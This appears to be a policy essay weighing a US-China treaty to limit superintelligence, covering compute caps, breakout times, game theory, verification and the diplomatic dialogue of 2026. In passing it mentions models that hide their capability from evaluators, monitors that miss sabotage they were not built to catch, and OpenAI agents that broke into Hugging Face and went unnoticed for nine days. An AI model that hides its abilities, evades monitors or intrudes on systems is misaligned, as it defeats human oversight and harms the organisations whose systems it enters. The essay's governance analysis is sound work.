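The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition describes the danger well, but nobody can safely test whether a model meets it. Evaluators would have to infer the answer from smaller tasks, and a model with that much ability might also be able to hide it.

The answer would also depend on things outside the model, including its chips and tools. Better vaccines or more secure computer networks might put a model back below the line without anyone changing it. If American evaluators thought a Chinese model could destroy humanity and Chinese evaluators disagreed, no measurement would settle the disagreement.

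On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry limit how far AI may surpass human capabilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could change as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

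Models do not surpass people evenly across subjects, however, so an average could hide a dangerous lead in one. The human baseline also rises as AI assistants improve, because a programmer with an assistant can do more than one without, and a higher baseline would raise the limit on AI. For its first threshold, OpenAI instead uses a requirement that is easier to check. Developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model, with perplexity and other tests as common benchmarks.

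A treaty could instead define the forbidden system by its maker's purpose, as the protocol on blinding lasers does. Such a rule would cover the many AI companies that now say they want to build AI that surpasses people at all mental tasks, but they could stop saying so and continue the same training run. The laser protocol also doesn't cover weapons made by accident. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence could be created that way, so the first article of their proposed treaty forbids activities that bring it materially closer as well as creating it.

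### The case for constraining the process

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, argue that states can limit how frontier AI is developed and deployed in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Each stage in producing a model, from buying the chips to releasing it, has a date and leaves records, which supports this view.

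An auditor can check whether a company followed rules about these stages, such as whether it declared a training run before starting it and whether outside evaluators finished their tests before staff began using the model. Two hostile governments could look at the same documents and reach the same conclusion, but they could hardly agree on whether a model was superintelligent.

A company can follow every step of the process, as Anthropic did with its pre-release audits, and still miss dangerous behaviour. Someone must therefore have the power to stop the process when the evidence points to danger. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body pause one training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

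A ban and a set of process rules differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the MIRI draft, a training run above 10^24 FLOP stays illegal until someone makes the case for allowing it, whereas under most process rules, a developer that has completed the required steps may go ahead unless a regulator finds a reason to object. The better default depends on whether governments could still act after the first serious mistake.

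### A ban and a looser limit compared

The table compares three options: a ban on superintelligence with no numerical limits, the MIRI draft, and a looser set of activity limits with a cap of 10^27 FLOP and mandatory testing.

| | Bare ban on superintelligence | Ban with a cap of 10^24 FLOP and chip controls | Cap of 10^27 FLOP with compulsory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of a violation | Poor, since parties can dispute what any model could do | Good for training and chips, poorer for research | Good for the cap, poorer for the quality of tests |
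| Time to breakout | Short, because development can go right up to the line | Months if a state keeps its large data centres | Months, with better models to help |
| Existing models | Allowed unless they meet the definition | Use allowed, large improvements forbidden | Use allowed under conditions |
| Civilian cost | Low until someone enforces it | No larger general models, perhaps for decades | Delays and testing costs |
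| Reversibility | A superintelligence may be impossible to withdraw | Governments can allow a postponed run later | Same as for the ban below the cap, but dangerous weights may already exist |

Breakout time depends heavily on the chips a state has when it leaves the treaty. Suppose a state openly leaves with a million H100s in declared data centres. At 40 per cent of top speed, the chips would perform about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra implies a training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the state could finish a run ten times as large in about 145 days. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce a superintelligence.

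A state that already had an Astra-sized model and could continue training it would save only about two weeks, so a high cap shortens the computation very little. It probably shortens breakout more by leaving the state with better methods, more experienced engineers and stronger models to help them. Reducing the number of chips has a larger and more certain effect on breakout time. With 100,000 H100s, the same run would take four years.

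Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state might need a decade or more to break out if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them. They decided against this because it would stop people from using today's AI. Under their draft, states would instead gather the chips in places that other states can watch and, if necessary, disable. They suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. If a state expelled the inspectors, it would be obvious at once, but sanctions rarely change a government's policy within 145 days.

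Civilians would give up a lot under the MIRI draft. A hospital could keep using its present models, and a developer could get permission for a larger medical model, but a firm that wanted a better general assistant would have to wait, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would also give up the American lead in AI. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would let customers keep getting better models for some time.

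The best argument for strict limits is that they can be reversed. A government that forbids a training run can allow it five years later, when it will probably be cheaper, but cannot undo a run after someone has copied and published the weights. The enforcement system may be harder to reverse, though, because an agency that tracks chips and researchers could remain after it is no longer needed.

### When the limits should end

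A ban without an end date needs conditions for lifting it, or companies and governments will suspect that it is permanent. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it.

Scher and colleagues give a more detailed list of conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, should have a record of solving problems over several years and should agree on which methods work. Governments should have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models. A single project under worldwide monitoring would then proceed cautiously. Leaders might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power first.

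These conditions are sensible but hard to turn into a legal test. A record of success with weaker models may not carry over to a superintelligence, and nobody can build a record with a superintelligence before one exists. Consensus is also hard to measure when some of the experts work for companies that would profit if the ban ended early.

Conditions like OpenAI's, which depend on monitoring, are easier to test. Evaluators could plant acts of sabotage in a model's work and count how many its monitors caught. If the monitors caught 3,000 in a row, evaluators could be about 95 per cent confident that the monitors miss fewer than one in a thousand. The test covers only the kinds of sabotage that people can think of and imitate, and a more capable model may invent others. The result could therefore justify raising a cap slightly much better than abolishing it.

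A fixed term would avoid arguments about whether the conditions had been met. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be long enough. They also reject the hope that AI could quickly do the alignment research, because early systems might be neither able to solve the problem nor safe to trust with it. A ban that ended automatically would also encourage everyone to prepare to race as soon as it expired.

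Under the draft, the executive council would decide when to lift the ban, and either the United States or China could block the decision. This would prevent one impatient government from ending the ban early. But a state that benefited from the ban could also keep it in place after the danger had passed, and the other would have to wait or withdraw.

### Whether restraint is rational

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, reaches a gloomier result using a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In his model, both countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both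 choose sabotage. An article in Fortune (2026) compares the rivalry to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. In that game, cooperation is stable as long as each hunter expects the other to cooperate.

Some invented scores show how these models differ. Suppose each government scores 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If racing alone scores 3, the game is a stag hunt, and a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If racing alone scores 5 instead, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is better whatever the rival does.

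Inspections can change the second game. If a government caught cheating ends up in an open race, it scores 2 instead of 5. When inspectors have a chance d of catching it in time, the expected score from cheating is:

5 − 3d

The expected score from cheating is less than 4, the score for keeping the agreement, once d, the chance that inspectors catch the cheat, exceeds one-third. If winning alone is worth 20, the expected score from cheating becomes 20 − 18d, and d must be at least 89 per cent to make cheating the worse choice.

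Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is therefore about what a state would gain by building superintelligence first. A leader who expects it to bring lasting dominance needs almost perfect inspections before signing, while one who expects it to escape its makers' control sees little to gain from building it first. Scher and colleagues are counting on leaders to become convinced that they would lose control, but wrote in 2025 that neither government was yet worried enough to agree to a halt.

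Lawfare makes a different case for restraint, arguing that a truce makes more sense when the race for a powerful military technology is closer, because cooperation can help both sides get it at about the same time and so preserve the balance of power. But a close race also makes cheating more tempting, since a few months of secret work could decide who leads.

### Would China cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing wants a treaty because it intends to break it. They write that American law would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. China is behind in models and hardware, so it would also gain by slowing everyone else down. They point to the Soviet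 Union's poor record on arms control treaties and to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles.

The difference between the two legal systems matters most where a treaty relies on each government to police itself. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an example of what can happen then. In the case of Versailles, however, Dodge and Hochberg say that the other powers knew what Germany was doing and lacked the will to act. Better inspections would not have helped, but consequences agreed in advance might have.

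Their claim that verification is almost impossible is less convincing. They argue that computing time, weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. This is largely right for weights, but inspectors can count chips and measure what they do, at least roughly. According to the authors' note, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this claim, and they edited it.

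Their alternative also depends on controlling hardware. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing, and to develop AI as fast as possible. They admit that present controls leak, and cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations looking for restricted chips through cloud services. Officials who cannot tell who is using a chip will have trouble enforcing either an export ban or a treaty. The export ban does have the clear advantage of not needing China's agreement.

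Export controls and a treaty can be compatible. In 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the nonprofit's podcast host, Rob Wiblin, suggests that stricter controls would put the United States in a stronger position if it ever wanted to negotiate one.

### What the leader would give up

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued against slowing down, saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which quotes him, puts China's best models about six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power.

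China stays close behind the United States partly by following American laboratories. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese laboratories distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proven and buy similar training data more cheaply. The newsletter estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not do this. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to follow. Lifland and colleagues give the same reason for thinking that American rules would slow China too.

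ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back from release for longer might preserve the whole lead. If distillation and similar methods speed China up by six months, a further six-month delay would deprive its laboratories of about six months of new models to learn from. Scher and colleagues estimate that a complete American halt, by contrast, would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a halt by both countries would last perhaps two years before someone else caught up, unless it applied worldwide.

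The same figures show why a leading state might prefer secrecy to a treaty. If the United States could stop China from following, its lead would roughly double, to more than a year. Under a treaty, inspectors might learn details of American methods and take them home, since nobody has yet proven the pass-or-fail checks described earlier against a state.

Secrecy may not be possible either. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, in which case it would have better access to some models than Washington does. If secrecy did work, Chinese leaders would have to guess how close the United States was to superintelligence, and they might assume the worst and act on it.

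### Sabotage in place of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, bases a policy on that fear. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seeks dominance through AI. A state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If governments know that their projects would be crippled before they finished, they have little reason to start them. The three call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

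This kind of deterrence has advantages. It doesn't require trust, inspectors or a signed agreement, so states have no promises to break. Large data centres are also easy to find and full of fragile equipment.

Deterrence by sabotage requires governments to know when a rival has crossed the line. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a bid for dominance may look like another commercial training run. If a government attacks too early, it may start a war over an ordinary product. If it waits, the other side may already have copied the weights to other sites, and bombing the original data centre would achieve little. Software improvements are even harder to see and to bomb. Nuclear deterrence also relies on a threat that nobody expects to carry out often, whereas a policy of sabotage could mean repeated attacks on the most valuable companies of a nuclear-armed state.

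Root's result is a reason not to rely on mutual sabotage. Two suspicious governments may end up sabotaging each other, but in his model both would be better off cooperating. The MIRI draft also allows disruption, but only as a last resort. It adds a published limit, inspectors and a procedure for disputes, so a government would have better evidence before acting and its rival would know what was likely to provoke an attack.

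### The dialogue since September

The two governments have agreed on much less than this. Before Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

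After the summit, the American statement announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement said more loosely that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and prevent its misuse together. It also said AI must remain under human control. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they reached the unwritten understanding, described earlier, on military decisions.

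A War on the Rocks article classifies the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control, because they restrain neither country, leave the balance of power unchanged and include no verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk that an accident will lead to conflict. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 for a similar purpose, while both kept building missiles.

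If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the US government. Washington could have used a hotline to explain early on that a company had lost control of a test, and to say which connections to block. But OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until nine days after the intrusion began. A government can pass on only what it knows, so a hotline works best alongside a domestic duty to report incidents quickly.

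Officials also have to settle who takes part. The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. It lists open-source models, China's access to American models and the relationship with chip export controls among the other matters to resolve. For any understanding that comes out of the dialogue, Brookings suggests a modest model based on an earlier restraint on the role of AI. Each government had its own reasons for that restraint, and they negotiated when and how to announce it. This method suits promises that both sides would keep anyway, but a training cap would require each side to give up something it wants.

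So far, the US and Chinese governments both want to win the AI race. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and 80,000 Hours describes him as strongly opposed to pacing frontier development or to any binding regulation of AI. In its latest five-year plan, China set out to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The plan doesn't explicitly reject a mutual slowdown, but it gives little sign that Beijing is preparing for one.

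American voters are more cautious. 80,000 Hours reports that four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans. After the November elections, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Congress could pass domestic limits over a veto, but it cannot negotiate with Beijing. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which can vote only after the president submits it.

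Scher and colleagues recognised in 2025 that there was no political will for their treaty, and proposed building up to it in stages. The first stage is confidence-building and transparency measures, which is roughly where the incident channel fits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but did not sign their first agreement limiting strategic missiles until 1972.
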